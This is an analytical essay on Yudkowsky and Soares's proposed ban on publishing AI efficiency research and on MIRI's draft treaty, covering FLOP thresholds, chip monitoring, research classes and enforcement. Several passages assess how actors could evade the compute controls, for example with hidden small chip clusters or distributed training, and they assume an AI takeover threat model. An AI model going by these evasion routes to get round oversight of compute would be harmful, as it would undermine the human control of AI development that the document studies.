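Yudkowsky and Soares address that weakness in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want governments to gather all the chips that could train or run more powerful AI into places where observers from several treaty countries can watch them. Nobody knows how to calculate how much computing power would be fatal, so they suggest a low limit. It would be illegal to keep more than eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024 (the chips that do most AI work) without monitoring.

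Yudkowsky and Soares also write that the law should forbid anyone to go on "publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques", and that humanity "probably cannot survive, if it goes on being legal". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in his *Book Review* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares add that it brings them no joy to say this, but they don't know how else humanity could survive.

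A chip limit this low might still not satisfy them, because better methods reduce the computation an ability requires. Eight chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second do about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year of continuous use. At that rate, an ability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP would take 400 years. If the requirement fell by 3× a year, the same chips could produce the ability in one year after about five and a half years of progress. At 16× a year, the median rate for catching up with an existing model, they could do so after a little over two. Chips rarely run at full speed, so the true times would be somewhat longer.

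The book calls for an end to publishing this research, but *Why a research ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares's defence of that demand on the book's website, alternates between making the research illegal and making its publication illegal. A company that could not publish could still improve its methods in private, but under their plan inspectors would monitor its chips, so it would have little chance to use its discoveries at scale. The remaining danger would come from small groups with a few unmonitored chips, which depend heavily on what other people publish. A ban on publishing would therefore be more effective as part of this plan than alone. The draft treaty that MIRI issued with the book goes further and would ban some of the research itself.

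### The reasoning behind the ban

Put together, the book and the website give an argument with these steps:

1. If anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone dies, in every country.
2. Nobody knows how many more discoveries it will take before AI systems can do AI research and build smarter AI systems. It could be one, or it could be five.
3. Better algorithms reduce the hardware a developer needs. If people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, governments would need much more intrusive controls, and those controls would fail sooner.
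4. A published method reaches anyone who can understand it, including people who would ignore a treaty.
5. Nobody can take the method back once it is public.
6. Governments should therefore stop people from publishing such methods now, without waiting to find out which one is fatal.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and it depends on the two points about publication, though they do not spell these out. They credit the transformer with starting the boom in language models because it made useful AI practical to train on specialised commercial hardware. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer equalled only about two years of ordinary progress, but a count of FLOP does not reflect that developers can spread a transformer's work over many chips much more easily than that of the older designs.

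The argument for ending publication depends mostly on the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, no matter who built it. Battery research also spreads everywhere and can't be recalled once published, but governments don't worry about that. The spread of AI methods is alarming only if one reckless group's success would be enough to cause a global catastrophe. If a small group's superintelligence caused only a local disaster, or if other AI systems could contain it, governments could tolerate a few people having dangerous methods, as they tolerate other crimes they can't entirely prevent.

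The point about consumer hardware matters nearly as much, because it determines whether monitoring chips would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares say it might happen but make no forecast. The measured rates of progress make it plausible for abilities that some model already has. But Gundlach and colleagues attribute most past gains to changes that help more in larger runs, which is a reason to doubt that the trend will bring a leading model to a home computer.

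Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a ban on publishing clever new algorithms couldn't stop scientists from thinking about efficient algorithms in private, and that some people might start an underground network to share results. But they argue that most people don't do things that seriously upset international law enforcement, and they estimate that the ban would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations". They say police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest, who would also lose most of their academic funding.

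The 99.9 percent figure is a guess, for which Yudkowsky and Soares give no data. If 100,000 people now work on AI methods, stopping 99.9 percent of them would leave a hundred, and a few of those might be very good. They compare such people to someone enriching uranium in a garage, but this understates how hard enforcement would be. Enrichment takes machinery and uranium that an investigator can look for, while someone can work out an algorithm on paper.

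The point about money is more convincing. A hundred people without salaries, large computers or open discussion would make slow progress and could rarely test their ideas at scale.

### Is the forecast certain enough to justify the cost?

Many reviews of the book are about whether superintelligence would kill everyone. Mowshowitz points out that the case for the research ban is a separate matter, because someone can agree that nobody should be allowed to build a superintelligence without believing that any particular measure would help.

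A reviewer for the libertarian magazine Reason calls Yudkowsky and Soares's proposals "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. AI is a general-purpose technology that already improves health and productivity, and in the reviewer's view a complete ban on researching it, with military enforcement, would put the world on a permanent wartime footing. The reviewer also fears that talk of extinction will concentrate power over AI in governments and established companies. A publication ban could easily do that, because a company with good unpublished methods would keep them, while newcomers could not learn such methods from published research.

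Yudkowsky and Soares want to end research and development "that could result in superintelligence", so the reviewer overstates their demand a little by writing that they want all AI research to stop. Their limits apply to training and running more powerful new AIs, so people could apparently keep using existing models. But they also say nobody can tell which discovery will be the fatal one, and regulators who accepted that would have to restrict most work on making general-purpose AI better or cheaper.

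Yudkowsky and Soares respond to concerns about the burden of restrictions by saying that most people's lives would hardly change if "some mad scientists are put out of a job". That is reasonable for the first year or two, but over decades people would go without whatever the research would have produced. The same methods that might let a small group build something dangerous would also let a hospital or a poor university run a useful model cheaply.

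Mowshowitz believes the plan would not create a dystopia and would restrict practical freedom less than Britain's Online Safety Act does now. A commenter noted that he gave no source for this. The comparison is mostly about monitoring computers, whereas a ban on publishing papers directly limits what scientists may tell each other. In the United States, such a ban would also face obstacles under free-speech law.

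The reviewer in the newsletter Transformer (*Book Review*) was more sympathetic. The reviewer quotes the publication ban and calls the book's remedies "draconian", but finds them "completely understandable" for people who believe that the next training run could be the last. The reviewer complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why governments should choose these particular measures or why other proposals fall short. A commenter replied that 233 pages can't address everything and that the website goes into much more detail. The website does explain how restricting research would help, but not why a milder rule, such as a licence or an official review before publication, would be inadequate.

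Collier discusses the chip limit, not the publication ban, but her objection applies to both. She thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's policies follow from specific beliefs that the book barely defends, above all that AI will jump rapidly from below human ability to far above it. If AI improves more gradually, researchers will get more than one chance to make it safe, and governments could wait for clearer evidence before restricting research.

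Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of Collier's essay that his arguments don't depend on a fast jump. Mowshowitz agrees with him in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He writes that the book's own takeover story includes no such jump, and he endorses the argument that several competing AIs would be more dangerous because developers would have less room for error and less to spend on safety. The reply is fair on the question of extinction. But Collier's point still weakens the case for a research ban, because a ban is most attractive if no useful warning will come, and gradual progress makes a warning more likely.

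In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) argues that nobody knows how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. He writes that less drastic measures could therefore be valuable, especially if superintelligence turns out to be fairly easy to control. But he also says that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high, so uncertainty about the forecast isn't enough to reject a ban. A sceptic needs to show that the ban would do little to reduce the risk, or would increase it.

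### Safety research and the underground laboratory

The LessWrong post *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* describes how a ban might increase the risk of existential disaster. It is written for readers who put the chance of such a disaster between 10% and 90%. They have much more to lose from a plan that backfires than people who think disaster is nearly certain.

The post's author worries that a publication ban would slow safety research by orders of magnitude, because the same work often makes AI both safer and more capable. For example, in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, researchers who understood a model well enough to find a dangerous goal might also see how to make it more efficient. Soares himself warned in April 2023 that interpretability research could become dangerous if it went well. The author asks whether the ban would cover safety research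 that might also improve capabilities.

The draft treaty only partly addresses this problem by letting an international agency make exceptions for safety evaluations. One commenter suggested moving all AI research into a single international project, which would publish its tests of what models can do but keep their designs secret. Anyone could still experiment on tiny models. This would preserve much safety work, but the many researchers outside the project would no longer see the details they need to check its claims.

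Some of the strongest supporters of restraint also disagree with the book about safety research. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks a wiser civilisation would be holding AI back a great deal. But he warns that the most extreme form of restraint, shutting down basically all AI development indefinitely, can fail to leave room for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to have the goals people intend. The delay is supposed to provide time for that work. He also rejects the view that people worried about safety should give up on technical research and campaign almost exclusively for restraint.

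Much of this disagreement comes from different expectations about whether AI can do the safety work. Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research could help a great deal, because human researchers are too few and too slow, and Kraus considers it perhaps the most important reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in the material Kraus discusses, that an AI capable of finding a solution on its own would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell which of its proposed solutions were right. If they are correct, a ban on stronger AI methods would block little safety research that would have worked, but if Carlsmith is, it could prevent the research that would have solved the problem.

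According to Mowshowitz's round-up, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in his review that he wished the book had explored ways of building AI other than large language models. A new kind of AI might be easier to control, but if it also performed better, a ban on publishing "more efficient and powerful" techniques would presumably cover it. Mowshowitz replied that people would probably have to stop racing ahead with language models before they could seriously pursue the alternatives.

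The LessWrong author also thinks a ban might only change who builds superintelligence first. At the moment a secret group has little chance against the large companies. If governments stopped the companies, such a group might get there first, and a group willing to break the law would probably not be the most careful. The publication ban would make this worse in one respect, because the group would not see new safety results either. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on police and intelligence agencies to find such groups.

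Another commenter thought the answer depends on how many resources it takes to build superintelligence. If it takes a great many, an underground group will probably fail and the plan could work. If it takes few, the plan could give the lead to people who break rules and hide their work, though the commenter thought the world was in deep trouble in that case anyway. The post's author believes superintelligence is relatively easy to build. A reader's view of the ban may therefore depend more on how much a small group could do with a few chips than on how likely extinction seems.

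A ban would also take years to negotiate, and the author expects companies that saw it coming to race harder while they still could. Researchers would have a similar incentive to publish everything before the deadline. The ban might then cause the release of methods it was meant to prevent, which governments couldn't undo.

### Smaller steps and the case for waiting

Several people who share Yudkowsky and Soares's fears would start with less restrictive measures. Mowshowitz reports that Peter Wildeford found their book overconfident and warned about the costs of shutting AI development down, but wrote that anyone who isn't at least slightly worried is "not getting it". Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, called the first two parts of the book the best general explanation of the danger, but said he would tell people to skip the third, which proposes policies. He expects the world to change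 in important ways before anyone builds a superintelligence.

In his Astral Codex Ten review, Scott Alexander describes a wider split between MIRI and what he calls incrementalists. The incrementalists think a cautious tone preserves their relations with universities, industry and government, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might respond to a plain one. A publication ban strains relations with universities more than most proposals do, because it would criminalize a normal part of a professor's job.

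Carlsmith thinks that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, since safety work takes time. He doesn't think an agreement between rival countries is hopeless. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You therefore have a strong reason to rush if your rival is rushing. But if your rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so you may well prefer to hold back too.

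This works only if each country believes the other is holding back. Inspectors can help by counting chips, but a country's best researchers might still be improving its methods in secret. Their published papers are one of the few ways a rival can follow what they know. A publication ban would remove that source, and each government might assume the other was secretly making progress.

In a note to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that governments might prefer measures that keep AI research legal for now but make it possible to stop it later. They advise against this because they consider the situation "already clearly out-of-hand" and doubt that it will get much clearer before it is too late. Elsewhere on the website, in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, they say they are not policy experts and describe easier laws as mostly stepping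 stones to more ambitious ones.

Mowshowitz defends the logic of the book's demands but declines to endorse them, because he isn't convinced that an international ban is the only way to survive. He writes that people who believe moderate measures would barely reduce the risk should ask for large ones, and that people who believe moderate measures would achieve more, as he does, should say so. He wants governments to prepare now for a treaty they may need later, by learning more about AI development and building the capacity to enforce an agreement.

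Preparing now and restricting later makes more sense for chips than for papers. A government that learns to track chips today can use that ability in five years, when most of the data centres will still be standing. But it will not be able to withdraw the methods that researchers have published in the meantime. If efficiency improves 3× a year, those methods would cut the computation needed to train an equally capable model by a factor of about 240. Keeping the option of stopping later therefore requires some way to hold back the most dangerous results now, even if it is much narrower than the ban Yudkowsky and Soares want.

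## MIRI's draft agreement: which research would be banned

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop people from publishing research on more efficient AI, and such a law would have to define that research. MIRI's Technical Governance Team tried to define it in a draft agreement, published by Scher and colleagues in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement and persuade other countries to join. Its fifteen articles include limits on training runs (Article IV), a duty to move AI chips to monitored sites (Article V) and restrictions on research (Article VIII). The restrictions would last until people can build superintelligence safely, which the team thinks could take decades.

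### The limits on training and chips

The draft agreement bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first give the training code, the training data and an estimate of the computation to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

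The ban has a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of these. Governments can't stop people from using the copies, but they could stop a company from using large amounts of computation to improve one.

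The team set the threshold for the main ban a little below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3. They expect models below that threshold to be safe if developers use the methods of mid-2025, and they wanted to leave some room for better methods. They describe their numbers as best guesses. The Coalition Technical Body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

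Scher and colleagues also avoid a weakness in Miotti's treaty, which counts only operations on 32-bit numbers. Under their agreement, a developer counts either every operation, whatever its number format, or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Switching to shorter numbers would therefore not hide any computation.

Article V would require any group of AI chips with more combined computing power than sixteen H100s to be kept at a monitored site. The H100 is a data-centre chip from Nvidia that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, are linked by a fast connection, or work together on the same job. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement compares sixteen H100s to the equipment of a well-funded university lab. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a limit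 of eight chips in their book, and Scher and colleagues say governments might have to lower the agreement's limit to eight.

### What sixteen chips can train

The chip limit is meant to make it impractical to break the training ban in secret. Sixteen H100s take about two years of continuous work to reach 10²⁴ FLOP:

16 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 6.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 723 days

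Scher and colleagues get 731 days from a more exact figure for the chip's speed. They assume that the chips work on 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles their speed, and that half of that speed goes unused, which cancels this out. The same chips reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so someone with a few unmonitored chips could exceed the monitoring threshold quite easily but would need two years to exceed the ban threshold.

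Better algorithms shorten this training time. The table shows how long sixteen chips need to train a model that used to take 10²⁴ FLOP, and how soon each gain would come under two of the estimated rates of algorithmic progress.

| Gain in efficiency | FLOP now needed | Time on sixteen chips | Years of progress at 3× a year | Years of progress at 16× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 0 | 0 |
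| 3× | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 1 | 0.4 |
| 10× | 10²³ | 72 days | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 100× | 10²² | 7 days | 4.2 | 1.7 |

If algorithms became ten times more efficient, the owner of sixteen hidden chips would still break the law by training this model, because a run of 10²³ FLOP needs approval. But the run would take ten weeks instead of two years, so an inspector or informant would have much less time to notice it. If algorithms became a hundred times more efficient, the run would be legal, because anyone may use up to 10²² FLOP without permission.

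Governments could respond by lowering the chip limit. To keep the time at two years after a tenfold gain, they would have to lower it from sixteen chips to fewer than two. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the limit would fall below a single H100 after about two and a half years. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the computing power of most consumer PCs, so the limit would reach ordinary home computers one to two years after that.

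A limit this low would be very hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They chose sixteen partly because lower limits would be even less feasible.

The research restrictions are meant to keep the chip limit useful for longer, but they would have to work very well to do so for decades. If better methods are to make sixteen chips no more than ten times as effective over twenty years, those methods can improve by only about 12% a year. The usual estimate is that they improve by 200% a year, or 3×.

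### Three reasons to restrict research

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think it is necessary because AI would keep improving through better algorithms if only computation were limited.

The most predictable problem is steady improvement in algorithms. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so does the size of the chip clusters that inspectors must watch, until they would have to watch consumer computers. The MIRI team doubts that anyone could do this and considers it morally undesirable in any case. They present a choice between restricting what some thousands of specialists may work on and monitoring everyone's computers. That is a good argument if the trend continues down to home computers, which remains doubtful.

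A single discovery could also save a great deal of computing power. The team's example is the transformer, with its estimated 7.2-fold saving. A similar discovery today would cut the two years needed on sixteen chips to about 100 days. Regulators can lower a threshold as steady gains make it too high, but a jump might give them little warning. The transformer is weaker evidence for the lack of warning, since about three years passed between the 2017 paper and OpenAI's GPT-3. But developers now have far more chips and people ready to use a new idea, so they would probably act on one sooner.

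Scher and colleagues worry especially about discoveries that get more out of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, or out of the computation a model uses to answer. Such discoveries could improve models that people have already downloaded. Someone with sixteen unmonitored chips could legally use 10²² FLOP to train one of these models further in a week. If a new method made fine-tuning ten times more efficient, that week of training would achieve what takes 10²³ FLOP today, the amount at which the agreement bans further training altogether.

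The third risk is that researchers find a different way to build AI. Nearly all leading systems today use deep learning, in which a computer adjusts the parameters of a large network. The team's examples of alternatives are:

- brain-inspired AI
- connectomics, which maps the connections between the cells of a brain
- fast genetic algorithms, which improve a program through repeated mutation and selection
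- the older approach in which people write a system's rules by hand

They think such approaches would probably need much less computation, so limits on FLOP and chips might not stop them.

They offer little evidence for this. They point out that people learn from far less data than today's AI systems, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. But a human brain starts with a structure that evolution shaped over a very long time, and learning from less data doesn't necessarily take less computation. None of the listed approaches has come close to matching the best language models.

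The team's better reason for including other AI methods in the law is that restricting only machine learning, in which a system learns from data, would give researchers an incentive to develop something outside the definition. Definitions also go out of date quickly. The notes to the earlier draft mention AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading human player at the board game Go in 2016. Its development doesn't fit neatly into the stages in which developers now build language models, so a law written around those stages might have missed it.

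### Article VIII, clause by clause

Paragraph 1 defines Restricted Research, the agreement's term for the work its rules cover. It limits the restrictions to research that "would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance". It lists four kinds:

- improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase a model's abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation that such systems need
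- ways of training one model on chips in many places, if they would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored sites, and training methods designed to evade the FLOP limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their parts
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The two items on chips protect the monitoring system. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, so a data centre using them would be easier to hide. A new manufacturing technique might let someone make chips outside the few factories that inspectors can watch.

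It is hard to say what counts as a material advance. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much today's systems would have to improve to do that, so nobody can measure how much closer a new method brings them.

Paragraph 2 permits and encourages research for particular applications, but only if the work "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Its examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

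Under paragraph 3, the Research Controls division of the Coalition Technical Body sorts Restricted Research into two classes, Controlled Research and Banned Research. Researchers may carry out Controlled Research, but their government must monitor it and make it available to the division for review. Governments must prevent anyone in their country from carrying out Banned Research. The draft gives no test for choosing between the two classes.

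Paragraph 4 forbids member countries to "assist, encourage, or share" Banned Research. This includes funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, or publishing it, supplying controlled chips or tools, and helping researchers collaborate. Scher and colleagues made the list long because people could split a project between countries. In their example, a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, and each of the three governments must stop its part.

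Read literally, paragraph 4 binds governments but not individuals. Paragraph 3 requires governments to prevent anyone from conducting Banned Research, but paragraph 4 doesn't require them to stop professors from teaching it or journals from publishing it. According to its notes, the team wants countries to prevent these activities too. Lectures on the transformer would apparently stay legal, because Restricted Research consists of new advances.

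Paragraph 4 also doesn't mention Controlled Research, and nothing else in Article VIII settles whether researchers may publish it. If they may publish it, a method that the division considered risky enough to monitor could reach developers worldwide within days, including those in countries outside the agreement.

Under paragraph 5, each member country sends a representative to the Research Controls division. The division answers questions from researchers, companies and governments about what the rules cover. It can also change the definition of Restricted Research and move the boundary between Controlled and Banned research, following the procedure in Article III.

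That procedure gives the United States and China the final say. They are the first members of the Executive Council, which supervises the Coalition Technical Body, and each can veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's Director-General can change the boundaries of Restricted Research immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, so either country could end an emergency ban by withholding its consent. For the ordinary procedure, Article III lists the articles whose technical details the body may propose to change, but omits Article VIII, which looks like a drafting mistake.

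Outside Article VIII, the agreement restricts new methods through the AI Technique Whitelist, a list of approved techniques. Any run above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on the list, so inspectors don't need to decide whether a new method is dangerous. But the list only controls the use of methods, so a researcher could still discover a better one in small experiments and publish it, unless the division had classed the work as Banned.

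### The earlier draft

MIRI issued an earlier version of the agreement with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its research rules, published as Article VIII on the book's website, are much broader.

| Subject | Draft issued with the book | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models that raises capability or efficiency | Methods that would significantly increase capability towards superintelligence or dramatically cut computation |
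| Distributed training | All distributed or decentralised methods | Methods that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored sites |
| Training on consumer hardware | Any method optimised for it | Not named; methods designed to evade the FLOP limits are covered |
| Approaches other than machine learning | All research | Only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
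| AI chips | Better manufacturing and better designs | Better manufacturing and better designs |
| Work on particular applications | No exemption in the article | Permitted and encouraged |
| Controlled and Banned classes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on funding, teaching or publishing Banned Research | Yes | Yes |

The earlier draft would have covered a lot of harmless work. It included improvements in the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use", so research into running an existing chatbot on half the electricity would have been Restricted Research. So would any research on AI that doesn't use machine learning, such as a new technique for solving logic puzzles. The division could have put both in the Controlled class, but someone would still have had to monitor them.

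The November agreement is narrower than the earlier draft, but researchers would find it harder to apply. The earlier draft required a laboratory to know whether a method improves a model's test scores or reduces its computation, which the laboratory can measure. *Article II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also defines which methods count, including architectures, optimisers, the selection and generation of training data, and training algorithms, and excluding techniques such as prompting that don't change a model's parameters. The November agreement keeps this definition, but its Article VIII no longer uses it. Researchers would instead have to judge whether a gain is significant or dramatic, and whether it leads towards superintelligence.

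The narrower wording also fits badly with the first of the team's reasons. Methods could improve 3× in a year through one great discovery or through twelve improvements of 10% each, because 1.1¹² is about 3.1. None of those twelve would be dramatic. If the division allowed all of them, researchers could cut the two years on sixteen chips to eight months within a year without breaking any rules.

In its notes to the November article, the team describes a broader ban than in the article itself. It writes that the ban "would need to cover all research" that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, including advances in how models run after training. The notes are consistent with the argument about steady gains, while the article reflects the team's hope that the restrictions can be narrow. Negotiators would have to choose between the broader wording, which would restrict much more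 work, and the narrower wording, which might allow most of the progress that weakens the limits on chips.

Scher and colleagues have not changed the rules since. Their 2026 conference version keeps the same limits on training and chips and gives the same three reasons, though one heading now refers to "prohibiting" research instead of "banning" it. It refers readers to the longer report for the text of the articles, including Article VIII. MIRI's May 2026 summary repeats the November wording on general-purpose AI and lists the same limits, including 10²³ FLOP for existing models.

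### Four examples

An optimiser is the rule that sets how much each parameter of a model changes after an error. Suppose a researcher invents one that trains any language model with half the usual computation, which equals nearly eight months of progress at 3× a year. The earlier draft names optimisers and restricts every improvement, so it clearly covers this one. Under the November agreement, coverage depends on whether halving the computation counts as a dramatic reduction. The division might decide that it does, but that would be harder to argue for an optimiser that saves 15%.

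The researcher also can't know how much an optimiser will save until she has tested it. Under a rule that depends on the result, she might learn only after finishing her project that it was illegal. Scher and colleagues expect some accidental discoveries and would have each country set up a secure way to report them. The Whitelist would keep the new optimiser out of every run above 10²² FLOP until the Coalition Technical Body approved it. Anyone who knew about it could use it in smaller runs.

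A hospital that uses standard methods to train a model to find tumours in scans is doing what paragraph 2 encourages. The training would rarely need anything near 10²² FLOP, and the Coalition Technical Body could make an exception if it did.

The exemption becomes hard to apply if the hospital's researchers invent a new kind of network for reading scans and it turns out to work on text as well. Similarly, the transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translating English into German and French, and an official who read their paper in 2017 could reasonably have classed it as work on a particular application. The exemption depends on whether a method is useful outside its field, and sometimes nobody discovers that until years after publication.

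Interpretability research doesn't aim to make AI more capable. The November agreement would allow most of it, because finding out why a model gives a certain answer doesn't materially advance progress towards superintelligence. But Article VIII has no exemption for safety research. If a team found that a third of a model's parameters did nothing useful and showed how to train models without them, the result could be banned as a large saving in computation. The earlier draft would cover even a small saving of this kind.

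The Controlled class suits interpretability research reasonably well. Researchers could continue their work, and the division could review their results for dangerous side effects before publication, if the agreement gave it that power. But reviews would take time, and researchers might avoid the most informative questions because the answers could turn out to be Restricted. That would be a serious drawback in a halt meant to give safety research time to succeed.

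Distributed training splits the training of one model between chips in different places. Each site trains its own copy and periodically exchanges updates with the others. Companies want to do this because one location may not have enough electricity for all their chips. Someone evading the agreement could use distributed training to combine many groups of chips, each too small for inspectors to notice. A hundred groups of sixteen H100s would cost about $50 million and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a week if they lost no time communicating. The agreement forbids this because chips that work together count as one group, but inspectors would first have to find them.

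Both drafts therefore restrict distributed training, though the November agreement covers only methods that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored sites. That could still affect harmless work. For example, hospitals sometimes train a shared model without exchanging patients' records. Each hospital trains on its own data and sends only the changes to the model's parameters. Whether a better way of doing this counted as a medical application or a Restricted method would depend on how well it worked for large models.

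The restriction may also come too late for distributed training. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its papers for a machine learning conference describes Robi Rahman's simulation of distributed training, which is based on published experiments. He found that groups of chips too small to trigger monitoring could train models that exceed every existing or proposed limit on computation. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP this way would take less than $4 billion of hardware. Nobody has trained such a model, but the simulation suggests that the published methods are already good enough for a rich and determined government to do so. Rahman recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting unregistered hardware, none of which depends on keeping new methods secret.

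### The objection that the line is vague

One reader of the agreement summed up Article VIII as a committee that decides what counts as research towards human-level AI and then bans it. The reader supported a ban but worried that the committee's members would face strong pressure to loosen the rules, and that they could easily claim to have drawn a good boundary when they hadn't.

Under the draft agreement, the Research Controls division would interpret the boundary between banned and permitted research as questions arose. Researchers could ask before starting a project, and the division could update its rules as the field changed. Scher and colleagues compare the division to the agency that makes everyday decisions about nuclear secrets in the United States. They leave many details to annexes that negotiators would write later, much as countries agreed inspection rules for nuclear power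 separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

A standing division would help honest researchers a good deal, much as tax authorities help companies by telling them in advance how they will treat an unusual transaction. But to explain clearly why a method is Banned, the division would have to describe what the method does, which would tell readers where to look, a problem tax officials don't have. If it kept its reasons secret, other researchers couldn't use its decisions to work out what is allowed.

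Biologists faced a similar question in 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of combining DNA from different species. Scher and colleagues cite the resulting voluntary guidelines as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions on their own work. The guidelines were easier to write than Article VIII would be, because the scientists could name the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from organisms that cause severe disease. MIRI argues for a broad ban because nobody can yet name the AI experiment that would lead to superintelligence.

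When the reader asked how to draw a better line, one of the drafters replied that the team had no good answers yet about the details of Article VIII. The reader had offered several ideas as starting points. One was to require researchers to name a specific task in advance, such as predicting how proteins interact. A task as broad as predicting text wouldn't qualify. Another was to ban any system that other researchers could copy into a different field with good results.

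The copying test is more precise than "materially advance" because someone can carry it out. It would have covered the transformer soon after publication, when researchers began using it for tasks other than translation. It would also cover much ordinary work, since a better way of recognising tumours in scans often recognises objects in photographs better too. And it can identify a method only after someone has built it, by which time the researchers may have shown it to colleagues or published it.

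MIRI has not yet settled which research would be banned. In 2026 Scher wrote a paper on checking whether countries obey restrictions on AI research but, according to MIRI, did not recommend any specific restrictions. It makes sense to study checking before the definition is settled, because some methods, such as protecting whistleblowers, would be useful under almost any definition. But if negotiators signed Article VIII as it stands, they couldn't expect researchers in rival countries to interpret it the same way.

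Negotiators might have several years to improve the wording. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path in which the United States and China first exchange information and begin tracking chips and AI research, then later negotiate limits on training and research. Researchers could keep publishing during those years, so negotiators would also need a lower training limit than the team proposed in 2025 to get the same protection.

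## MIRI's draft agreement: how a research ban would be checked and enforced

Research is much harder to detect than a large data centre. To check the research ban in Article VIII of the draft agreement, Scher and colleagues therefore propose tracking the people able to do the research and protecting anyone who reports a violation (Articles IX and X).

### What each government would do

Under Article IX, every member country would make one agency responsible for knowing the researchers and organisations whose work comes close to Restricted Research. The agency would explain the rules to them so that fewer people break the rules by accident.

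The draft agreement would also have countries punish violations, passing new laws where needed. It requires only that penalties fit the violation and are strong enough to deter. In its notes, the team cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which people can go to prison for disclosing nuclear secrets. It also suggests that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Rewards could help too, since a halt to AI research would put many specialists out of work at once. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs.

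Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and lost investment would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion to effort, researchers at the 10% level would take twenty years to make the progress they now make in two. If algorithms now become 3× more efficient each year, that is a 9× gain, and the limits on chips might still work. If the rate is 16× a year, the gain is 256×, and sixteen hidden chips could do as much as about 4,000 can today. Progress would probably fall by less than effort, because a smaller group would try the most promising ideas first.

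Some researchers doing permitted work will discover a banned method by accident, and each country must give them a secure way to report it. The country then shares the report with the Research Controls division. Article X bars the coalition's staff from withholding any information from the United States or China, so a report explaining how to cut training costs tenfold would give the method to the two governments best able to use it. If the report described only what the method achieves, inspectors would struggle to recognise it in someone else's code.

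### Interviews, job records and auditors

Article IX also lists optional ways for countries to check on one another. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do Restricted Research or who work in related fields. The researcher's own government may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This protects the researcher from foreign officials, but a scientist whose government had ordered secret research would be unlikely to admit it in front of that government. Interviews are therefore better at exposing research that a company hides from its government than secret government research.

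The coalition could also monitor where these people work. Barnett thinks there are so few top researchers that a government would find it hard to recruit them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. He says this check could fail if researchers moved to a country that refuses to cooperate, and that a state with no secret programme couldn't prove that it had none while keeping inspectors out of its classified laboratories.

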